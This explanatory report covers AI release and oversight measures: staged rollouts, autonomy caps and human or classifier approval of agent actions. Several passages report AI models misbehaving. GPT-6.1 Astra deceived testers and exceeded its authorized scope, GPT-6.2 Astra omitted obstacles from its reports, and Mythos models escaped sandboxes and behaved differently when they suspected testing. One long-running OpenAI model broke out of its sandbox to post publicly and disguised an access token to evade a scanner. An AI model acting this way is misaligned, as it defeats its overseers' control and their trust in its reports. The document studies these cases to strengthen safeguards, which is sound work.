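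Once the update was public, OpenAI corrected it quickly, and the whole revision time was about five days. The company monitored use over the weekend and by Sunday, 27 April, had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could act this quickly because it still had the old version, and because users could see the fault in single replies and complained widely, as VentureBeat (2025) reported. A fault such as dependence on the model would be much harder to spot in a weekend.

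The rollout left little time to use this information. The update reached everyone in two days, and the signs of a problem became clear on the fourth. If OpenAI had stopped at 5% of users until then, roughly 25 million weekly users would have received the update instead of 500 million. Complaints from within that smaller group would probably have revealed the problem.

OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behavior such as sycophancy or deception, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. It also added sycophancy tests and planned an optional early phase for volunteers. The first promise most directly addresses what went wrong, since OpenAI had overruled a warning before launch. In a passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI also acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with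 ChatGPT change over time.

### Opening a model but withholding some functions

Developers in 2026 have also staged access by what a model can be used for. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to security partners and organizations such as the US government because the model was unusually good at finding software flaws, as South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports. On 9 June, Anthropic released a public version with guardrails against use in risky areas such as cybersecurity, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (2026).

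Anthropic now offers the same underlying model under two names. Paying customers get Claude Fable, which passes most biology research and high-risk cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. Vetted organizations can apply for Claude Mythos, which lacks some of these safeguards.

The delay before such functions spread gives other people time to prepare, particularly those who must repair vulnerable software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, worked with successive Claude models during 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead, who found that fewer and subtler bugs remained after each round. But he also reported that November's Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many bugs as its predecessor. A head start can therefore help defenders without clearing the backlog, and smaller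 software projects may need longer than Mozilla.

Experience at one stage can also help a developer loosen restrictions at the next. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the newer model's safeguards are equally robust. To confirm this, Anthropic would have to count the harmful requests that got through as well as the requests blocked.

Limits on what users may request do little to stop a model that misbehaves without being asked. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that the models had to escape to solve most of the tasks. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Since June, paying customers had had access to Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5. The improvement from Mythos 5 to 5.2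 is large, but Mythos 5.2 also suspected that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

OpenAI followed a similar plan with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning the model might find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. On 3 September, OpenAI opened it to organizations in the Daybreak Access program and promised paying users access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The standard version refuses advanced tasks such as writing a working exploit demonstration, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI planned to allow those tasks first for a group of testers and then for defenders through another program, Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also monitors the model in use and can pause or end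 an activity that looks seriously misaligned, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Giving the first organizations access a few days before paying customers allows enough time to catch obvious faults, but not those that take longer to appear. The limits on cyber functions lasted longer, though they too may be short-lived. In November, OpenAI began openly selling models whose capabilities were comparable to those it had restricted to approved security teams two weeks earlier, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*. OpenAI's safeguards may keep ordinary customers from using everything such a model can do, but they are then the only barrier, and OpenAI had to adjust the new models' refusals after finding the models easier to trick into answering high-risk requests.

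### Stopping before the first public stage

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model showed more deceptive behavior in internal tests than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

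This is the clearest case here of a failed condition stopping a release. The condition concerned the model's conduct, and OpenAI enforced it shortly before a developer conference, when a new product would have been useful. The company then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement.

OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. The commentator thezvi quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and argues that equal scores may mean OpenAI is losing ground, since tests become more misleading as models get better at recognizing them. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly for a similar fault. These findings compare GPT-6.2 Astra with the older GPT-6 Astra, so it may still be an improvement on GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders would need a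 numerical threshold to check whether it met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet.

OpenAI opened GPT-6.2 Astra to several paid plans and to developers on the same day (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). A version for everyday chat went to paying subscribers and business customers the following week, with no date for free users (GeekWeek, *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*). Starting with paying customers spreads out a launch, but it works as a staged rollout only if bad results in one group can delay access for the next.

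### Whether developers need a wide release to learn

OpenAI has long defended *iterative deployment*, the practice of releasing models early and improving them through experience. After the GPT-4o rollback, it argued that its tests can't predict every problem and that real use helps it find subtler ones. It had also seen many people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was less common a year earlier, and internal tests could hardly have covered this habit before users formed it. The sycophantic update also supports the argument, because within days the public exposed a fault that OpenAI's process had let through.

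Critics can reply that this way of learning is acceptable only when the harm is reversible. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o within days, but that could not undo any decision someone had made on the flattering model's advice. A rollback also cannot undo the harm from an attack that has already succeeded.

Much of the benefit comes from releasing a system early, and a developer can do that without releasing it widely. Over about 30,000 uses, the developer has a 95% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses, provided that someone recognizes it. Finding rarer failures takes many more uses. If a rare failure is also severe and irreversible, finding it through a wide release means letting it happen, so the developer would do better to forecast it or withhold the function that makes it possible.

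The case for wide release is stronger when developers need to learn about effects that appear only once many people use a system, such as a change in how a community talks or a sudden interest from organized criminals. A trial with a thousand volunteers scattered around the world would reveal neither. For community effects, a developer could open the system to one whole town or region and compare it with another without access, which would reveal some of what a wide release would while putting fewer people at risk. These considerations favor small, early stages where people can repair the damage, and more testing and tighter limits where they can't.

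### Why open weights leave no later stage

All the later stages depend on the developer running the model on computers it controls. Once it publishes the weights, the parameters that make up the model, anyone can keep a copy. The developer can't restore an older version on other people's machines, stop an activity there or see how people use the model. Roetzer said in an article by the Marketing AI Institute that there would have been no rollback of the GPT-4o update if the model had been open.

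OpenAI could release GPT-2 in stages because it published four separate models, and at each step it still controlled the larger ones. A developer can also offer a model as an online service first and publish the weights last. Its decision to publish then has to allow for every harm that people may discover afterwards, including harms that take a long time to appear. Three million uses of the online service without problems are evidence about the model behind the developer's filters, but people who download the weights can leave out those filters and retrain the model to stop refusing.

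## Capping what a system may do without a person

An autonomy cap limits how much a system may do for any one user before a person has to review its work. A company can still apply this cap after a model has reached everyone, unlike a staged rollout, which controls who can use the system.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines the autonomy of an agent (an AI system that acts through tools such as a web browser) as the extent to which its developer designed it to operate without the user's involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. A program that runs calculations in the background with nobody watching has high autonomy. The range of tools is also a separate choice, and the background program is fairly safe because its only tool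 is a calculator.

### A scale based on the user's role

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. For AI agents, it adopts Feng and colleagues' scale, which has five levels, each named after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Controls the user needs | Example, June 2025 |
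|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request and leaves planning and matters of preference to the user | Control of the plan; a say before each action | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user, who can edit its work | A way to take over and hand back; a shared view of progress | OpenAI Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for the user's expertise and preferences | Ways to give detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research |
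| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless it gets stuck, reaches a risky state or needs approval | Approval of consequential actions; a choice of when the agent must ask | Devin |
| 5 | Observer | Plans and does everything, leaving a log | An emergency off switch | The AI Scientist |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with one request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and use the same model and tools at each level. At level 1, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. At level 3, the agent asks which literature to explore further. At level 4, it chooses a format and asks only for confirmation, and at level 5, it delivers the finished report.

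People have much less opportunity to correct an agent's objective at level 4 than at level 3. A level-3 agent keeps asking what the user wants, so the user can add preferences missing from the original request while the work is under way. A level-4 agent mostly asks for a yes or no. At level 5 the user can stop the agent but can't redirect it. The user in this scale may also be another AI agent, so even level 1 doesn't guarantee that a person is involved.

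Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could test agents and issue *autonomy certificates*, each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given setting. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the model, tools or setting changed. Their proposed test has an agent attempt tasks alone, then adds help from a user until the agent succeeds often enough. This measures how much help the agent needs, but a company relying on a cap also needs to know whether the agent will respect the cap when exceeding it would help the agent succeed.

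### What a cap can limit

The scale describes the user's role but sets no numerical limits. A level-4 agent might run for a minute or a month between approvals, so a company also needs limits stated as numbers or lists.

| Limit on | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | How long harm can build up before a check | How much the agent does in that time |
| Steps | The number of actions | The size of each action |
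| Spending | The money the agent can lose directly | Harm that costs nothing to cause |
| Permissions | The files, accounts and commands the agent can use | Misuse of the things it may use |
| Network reach | The outside systems it can affect | Damage inside the barrier, and flaws in the barrier |
| Number of copies | The total rate of work | What each copy does, and whether copies cooperate |

A time limit allows more work whenever the developer speeds up the model. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) mentions a fast mode in which Claude Opus 4.6 generates output 2.5 times as quickly, so it can do two and a half hours of normal-speed work in an hour. Running ten copies at once also allows more work in the same time, and the copies may communicate, as OpenAI's agents did on their improvised message board. A limit on the number of steps avoids the problem of speed,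 but a single step can still do serious damage, such as deleting a database.

A spending limit restricts what an agent can buy, but it doesn't prevent other losses, such as those from giving goods away. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts how an Anthropic agent running a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal* lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

On some tasks, a spending limit also sacrifices little useful work. METR compares how much improvement people and AI agents achieve for the same money, and calls the budget at which they do equally well the *expenditure horizon*. In a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, the horizons of six AI models ranged from $0 to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Above that amount, people achieved more for the same money, so a $3,300 cap would have sacrificed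 very little. This was a single task, and newer models may do better.

A kill switch triggered by particular events requires someone to foresee those events, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, and an agent in a new situation may do harm that nobody foresaw. Fixed limits don't depend on that foresight. A time limit, for example, ends the run whatever the agent is doing. It may also end the run halfway through moving a customer's records, so the company should place the stops where the work is in a consistent state.

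### Setting a cap from a tolerable loss

The rule in the database example, $T < H - R$, suits a harm that becomes irreversible at a deadline. Other harms grow steadily, and a company can afford some of the loss. Let $\ell$ be the most that one copy can lose per hour, $N$ the number of copies and $L$ the loss the company can tolerate. If the copies keep running until the correction is in place, the loss can continue for $T + R$ hours, so

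$$N\ell\,(T + R) \le L \;\Longrightarrow\; T \le \frac{L}{N\ell} - R.$$

Suppose a shop's agent answers complaints, and its proxy objective is the number it closes. The agent finds that it can close complaints quickly by paying refunds the shop doesn't owe. The payment system allows at most $50 per refund, and one copy can pay 40 refunds an hour, so $\ell$ is $2,000. The shop can tolerate a loss of $30,000, and its staff need 5 hours to correct the agent after a review.

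One copy can then run for 10 hours between reviews. Two copies can run for only 2.5 hours, because doubling the rate of loss halves the total time available, but correction still takes 5 hours. With three copies, the limit is zero. A new model that works twice as fast has the same effect as a second copy, so the shop has to recalculate the cap each time it changes models.

A quick stop helps here, as in the database example. If the reviewer can suspend refunds within half an hour, that half-hour replaces $R$, and three copies can run for 4.5 hours. The shop could instead give all the copies a shared budget of $30,000 and refill it only after a review, which would limit the loss however fast the copies worked. But an agent can also close complaints by rejecting valid ones, which uses none of the budget, so the shop would still need a time limit.

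### How much autonomy people allow

Anthropic studied how people use its models in late 2025 and early 2026. It measured how long Claude Code, its programming agent, worked before finishing, asking a question or being interrupted. It also sampled 998,481 *tool calls* (single actions such as running a program) from agents that its customers had built. Claude classified the calls because Anthropic's privacy rules kept staff from reading them.

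Claude Code usually worked alone only briefly, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. But the threshold for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat. A one-hour cap would therefore have cut short fewer than one turn in a thousand, though those turns probably included some of the most ambitious work. The threshold did not jump when new models came out, which suggests that its rise reflected users' habits as well as the models' capability.

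Users let Claude Code act without any manual approval more often as they gained experience, from about 20% of sessions among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic reads this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the product asks for approval by default, so some users may have changed the setting only because they disliked it. They may also have taken on harder tasks, which need more interruptions. The most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and to stop Claude when it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Neither reason is evidence that users would notice a harm outside the task they had set.

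Of the tool calls made by the customers' agents, 80% appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as upper bounds, because Claude sometimes reported a person where there was none. The study covers one company's models, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can test the results.

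These figures suggest that many users will eventually remove a cap if the settings let them. A company that relies on a cap to protect other people should enforce it where users can't change it.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. During that internal use, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not revealed.

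One task was a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model doing the task to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions called for a submission on the public site GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, then submitted its results. Earlier models had given up at that point. A half-hour limit might have ended the run in time, though the model could have resumed the search in its next run. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

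On another task, the model tried to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a scanner blocked it for using an access token, it split the token into two disguised pieces and had its program rejoin them later. A check on individual actions could allow each of these steps, even though nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

These cases show that autonomy is only partly a design choice separate from capability, because a sufficiently capable and persistent model may find a way around the limits its developer sets.

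OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use. It built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the entire run and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Unlike a fixed cap, this lets the model keep going for as long as the monitor detects no problem.

To test the safeguards, OpenAI reran the model in a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill in its computing environment. The command timed out, so the lack of damage was partly luck. OpenAI gives no detection rate, and it again tested its monitoring on failures it already knew about.

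OpenAI restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It published this account on the same day it traced the Hugging Face intrusion to agents in its own cybersecurity tests. Limits on one use of a model do not protect against similar models running elsewhere without them.

### Why a fixed cap gives up more as models improve

METR estimates an agent's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing by itself, measured by how long human experts take. To find it, METR times experts on a set of tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from those times. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model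 to score above 16 hours. The horizon has recently doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Suppose a company requires a check after every piece of work that would take a person an hour. If the horizon starts at 16 hours and keeps doubling every four months, the cap falls further behind what the model can do:

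| Months later | 50% time horizon | One-hour cap as a share of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 6.3% |
| 3 | 27 hours | 3.7% |
| 6 | 45 hours | 2.2% |
| 12 | 128 hours | 0.8% |

A task at the limit of the model's ability would need 15 interim checks at the start and 127 a year later. If each check takes ten minutes, that is 2.5 hours of a person's time at first and about 21 hours after a year. These figures overstate the loss, since few companies would let an agent work alone on tasks at its 50% horizon, where it fails half the time. A cap on the model's own running time could also cover far more work, because task length here is measured by how long a person would take.

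METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Too few of the tasks are long enough, and The Decoder reports that the results are not robust enough for precise comparisons or extrapolation. The uncertainty is large even below 16 hours. According to Lee, METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Fithian (2026) calculates in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

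The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. If that ratio still held, a system with a 16-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of about 10 to 24 minutes in visual computer work, and a one-hour cap there would be too long. In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that models asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that METR's staff considered useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that horizons on real work are far shorter, and grew much more slowly between June and October, than the METR trend would predict.

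The case for raising a cap is strongest where a program can check the result. It is weaker for work that depends on judgment, where a proxy objective is also more likely to omit something important. A company could let an agent work without a person for a day when optimizing code and for an hour when handling complaints, and review both limits with each new model.

### Whether some autonomy should never be allowed

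*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) calls for a permanent limit on AI autonomy. It ranks systems by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the output determines which path the program takes, which tools it uses and when it continues. At the top level, the model writes and runs new code. Below that level, developers control which code the agent can use and can block some dangers in advance, but a top-level agent can create security breaches they did not foresee.

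Mitchell and colleagues compare the benefits and risks of greater autonomy for 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. More autonomy can make an agent more helpful, but it also increases risks to privacy, safety and security. They find no clear benefit in removing human control entirely. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported over 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

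Their evidence comes from research literature, product descriptions and news reports, and they do not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. The missile case supports having people verify an alarm before acting on it, a narrower rule than banning every fully autonomous agent. Feng and colleagues allow exceptions, such as an agent in a closed simulation or a task so complex that a person's intervention demonstrably makes the result worse.

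The ceiling also depends on the definition of full autonomy, which Mitchell and colleagues give as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". If an agent must be able to exceed its constraints to count as fully autonomous, a programming agent that stays in its sandbox is acceptable, and the ceiling applies to agents that can get out. OpenAI's long-running model would then have crossed the ceiling even though nobody chose to build a fully autonomous agent. A developer would have to set a model's limits and also test whether the model can break them.

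The main commercial objection is that people buy agents so that they don't have to supervise them. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that oversight can be expensive and can undermine an agent's "core value proposition", its ability to operate autonomously. They raise this as a difficulty for regulators, not as a reason to give up on oversight. The objection is strongest against short time limits, which prevent an agent from working overnight, and weaker against limits on permissions or network access, since an agent can work all night without access to the payment system.

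European law lets the companies that use AI agents decide much of what those agents may do without a person. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee and stop them. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the companies deploying those systems must assign competent people to oversee them, but have no clear duty to put in place all the measures the provider specifies. Many agents fall outside the high-risk category, and the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

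## Requiring a person to approve consequential actions

Human sign-off, unlike an autonomy cap, pauses an agent only before specified kinds of action. The agent can't continue until a person approves, so the protection depends on that person recognizing a bad request, often within a few minutes and after approving dozens of good ones.

### Which actions need approval

Reviewers should prioritize four kinds of action. Some are irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a record or publishing private data. Some are costly, and the company should set its threshold for these on the running total, because an agent can split one large payment into many small ones. Others affect people who never agreed to the agent's involvement, like the gym customer who lost a place on a waiting list. The last kind changes the agent's own permissions, monitoring or objective, which could remove every other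 limit on it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* contains a similar list. In this mode, a separate AI model, called a classifier, approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The default rules block more than twenty kinds of action, including mass-deleting cloud storage, sending internal data outside the company, disabling logs, changing the agent's permissions and altering shared jobs that the agent did not create. The agent may read files and edit those inside the user's project without this check, because the user can review the edits later through version control.

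These rules have to apply to what an action does, however the agent presents it. If an agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the classifier examines the program. It treats a chain of linked commands as a single action. The classifier also has to determine how much the user authorized. When an Anthropic user said "cancel my job", the agent searched the computing cluster for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job could have belonged to someone else.

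The list of actions that need approval can stay short, because few of the actions in Anthropic's study of its customers' agents appeared irreversible. But a short list, like alerts for specific behavior, misses gradual harms, such as a recommendation system's effect on a community.

### What the approver must see and be able to do

An approver needs to see the exact action, what it will affect, whether anyone can reverse it, and what the user originally asked for. The approval request should keep the agent's explanation separate from these facts. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. When Anthropic included both those messages and the output of the agent's tools, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions. People can be persuaded too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and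 Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do.

The approver must be able to refuse, ask for changes or stop the agent, and must know the work well enough to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an agent's output should approve it, and that employers drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. The request for approval also has to come early enough. Reichel and colleagues point out that reviewing a finished program can't always make up for requirements that misstated what people needed.

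If the approver does not answer, the agent should treat the silence as a refusal, because silence often means that nobody has looked at the request. If silence counted as consent, dangerous actions would get through most easily when reviewers were busiest. Claude Code has a similar safeguard. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent must stop and ask a person. If it has no way to ask one, the process ends.

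Waiting for approval can do damage when an agent controls something that must keep running, such as a cooling system. In that case, the company should choose a safe fallback in advance, such as leaving the cooling on, instead of letting the agent carry out an unapproved action.

### How many reviewers a company needs

Suppose a company runs 200 agents, each of which asks for approval six times an hour, and each review takes 3 minutes. The 1,200 requests create 60 hours of work every hour, so the company needs 60 reviewers working without a break, or 75 if each spends 80% of the time reviewing. If only 2% of those requests need approval, 24 an hour remain. They take 72 minutes to review, so two people can handle them by each spending 60% of the time reviewing.

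Reviewers need that spare time because requests arrive unevenly. A reviewer who has nothing to do for ten minutes can't save those minutes for a busy period. For one reviewer, with requests arriving at random and review times that also vary randomly, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before a review begins:

$$W = s\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

Here $s$ is the average review time and $\rho$ is the load, the share of the reviewer's time that the requests take up. With 3-minute reviews, the wait grows as follows:

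| Load on one reviewer | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 minutes |
| 80% | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 57 minutes |
| 99% | Almost 5 hours |

When a reviewer's workload rises from 90% to 95% of capacity, the spare time for clearing a backlog halves, so actions wait roughly twice as long for approval.

Requests wait much less when reviewers share a queue. With two reviewers at 60% load, the average wait would be less than 2 minutes, and with 75 reviewers at 80% load, there would be almost no wait. This works only if any reviewer can judge any request. If each request has to go to the one specialist who knows a particular database, the wait at 80% load is 12 minutes again.

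A small team has little spare capacity. When one of the two reviewers goes to lunch, the other can handle only 20 of the 24 requests that arrive each hour. If a new model makes the agents twice as fast, 48 requests arrive each hour, and the two reviewers together can handle only 40. Agents that are waiting for an answer stop sending new requests, so the overload eventually leaves agents idle. Managers may then push for faster reviews. Cutting each review to 90 seconds halves the staff the company needs, but reviewers then have half as long to notice that something is wrong.

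### How approval becomes routine

Users of Claude Code accept almost every permission request. Anthropic first reported a rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users approve without checking. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they examine plans more closely than single commands, though they may also reject a plan simply because they want something different.

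A better test includes a request that people should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

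Anthropic was testing its own product and has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. The testers were also working in an artificial environment, and people protecting their own code might be more careful. Still, the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands early in the session, before they had seen many prompts. Reducing the number of requests therefore may not be enough to make approval reliable.

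Reviewers face a similar problem when AI helps their colleagues write more code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of *pull requests* (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. By April 2026, active developers were submitting 2.09 times as many per person as in early 2025. The company's total had risen 3.1-fold but its number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

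| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Most of the additional pull requests were therefore approved without comment or received no human review. Because the total had also tripled, the percentages imply that roughly nine times as many pull requests went without human review as before.

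Quality did not visibly collapse, as developers reversed about the same share of changes as before. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. Reviewers may also have read a change carefully before approving it without comment, so the study shows that written scrutiny fell, but not how much harm got through. The setting was also unusual because the company put no limit on its developers' use of AI tools and had set a public target for output.

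### Whether oversight erodes the overseer's skill

Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewers become less able to oversee agents as they use them. They build on the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators get less practice as a machine does more, and so are least prepared when it fails. A developer who approves code all day but seldom writes any may gradually get worse at recognizing bad code.

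*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues its position from other people's research and does not test it with a new experiment. It cites some of the more direct evidence that people learn less when AI does part of the work. In randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin, developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. These experiments are weaker evidence on whether experienced reviewers lose a skill they already have.

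One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The comparison does seem weak, but only studies that follow the same reviewers for several years would show how far practice makes up for lost skill.

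### Remedies and how far anyone has tested them

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several ways to keep reviewers alert. Reviewers could record their own judgment before seeing the agent's recommendation, or review related actions as a group. Employers could rotate reviewers, enforce breaks and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. They could also plant known errors, called *canaries*, and give reviewers who miss one a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues do not test these remedies in combination, and they cite early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

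Anthropic's experiment was in effect a canary test, and it shows that planted errors can measure attention. It did not measure whether people become more careful after learning that they have missed one. An employer could test this by telling half its reviewers about their misses and comparing the two groups a month later.

There is more evidence for automated screening. Anthropic reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for its staff. At that rate, it would wrongly block about 5 of the 1,200 hourly requests in the staffing example, few enough for one person to check. But it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

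In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change does not authorize an agent to overwrite the change's history. The safety company Apollo Research later attacked the classifier with artificial cases. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic made this mode the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

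The classifier and the human approver should therefore have separate roles. The classifier can screen every action without fatigue. The approver can review actions on a short list that always require approval, even when the classifier does not flag them. If people see only what the classifier blocks, nobody will catch the actions it wrongly allows.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulties of having more code changes to review. In its survey, 79% of developers used AI to understand proposed changes or guide their review. Interviews suggested that teams may adopt AI review because they already have too much to read.

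Bodkin and colleagues call it "meaningless" for a person to approve AI-written work they don't understand. They propose *comprehension audits*, in which an independent auditor selects a piece of work and has the people responsible for it explain, without AI help, how it works and why they designed it that way. If they can't, the company pauses the release of any system that depends on the work until they have closed the gap in their understanding.

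If a quarter of all work would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits. An audit after approval can't prevent the first harmful act, but the prospect of one gives reviewers a reason to understand what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues have evidence that human review is getting thinner in open-source AI projects. They propose the audits, but their data don't measure whether audits would reverse that trend.

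### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under the article, they should also remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act does not clearly specify how much overseers must understand. The EU has postponed these rules, among others.

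The article sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. The organization using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the double check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

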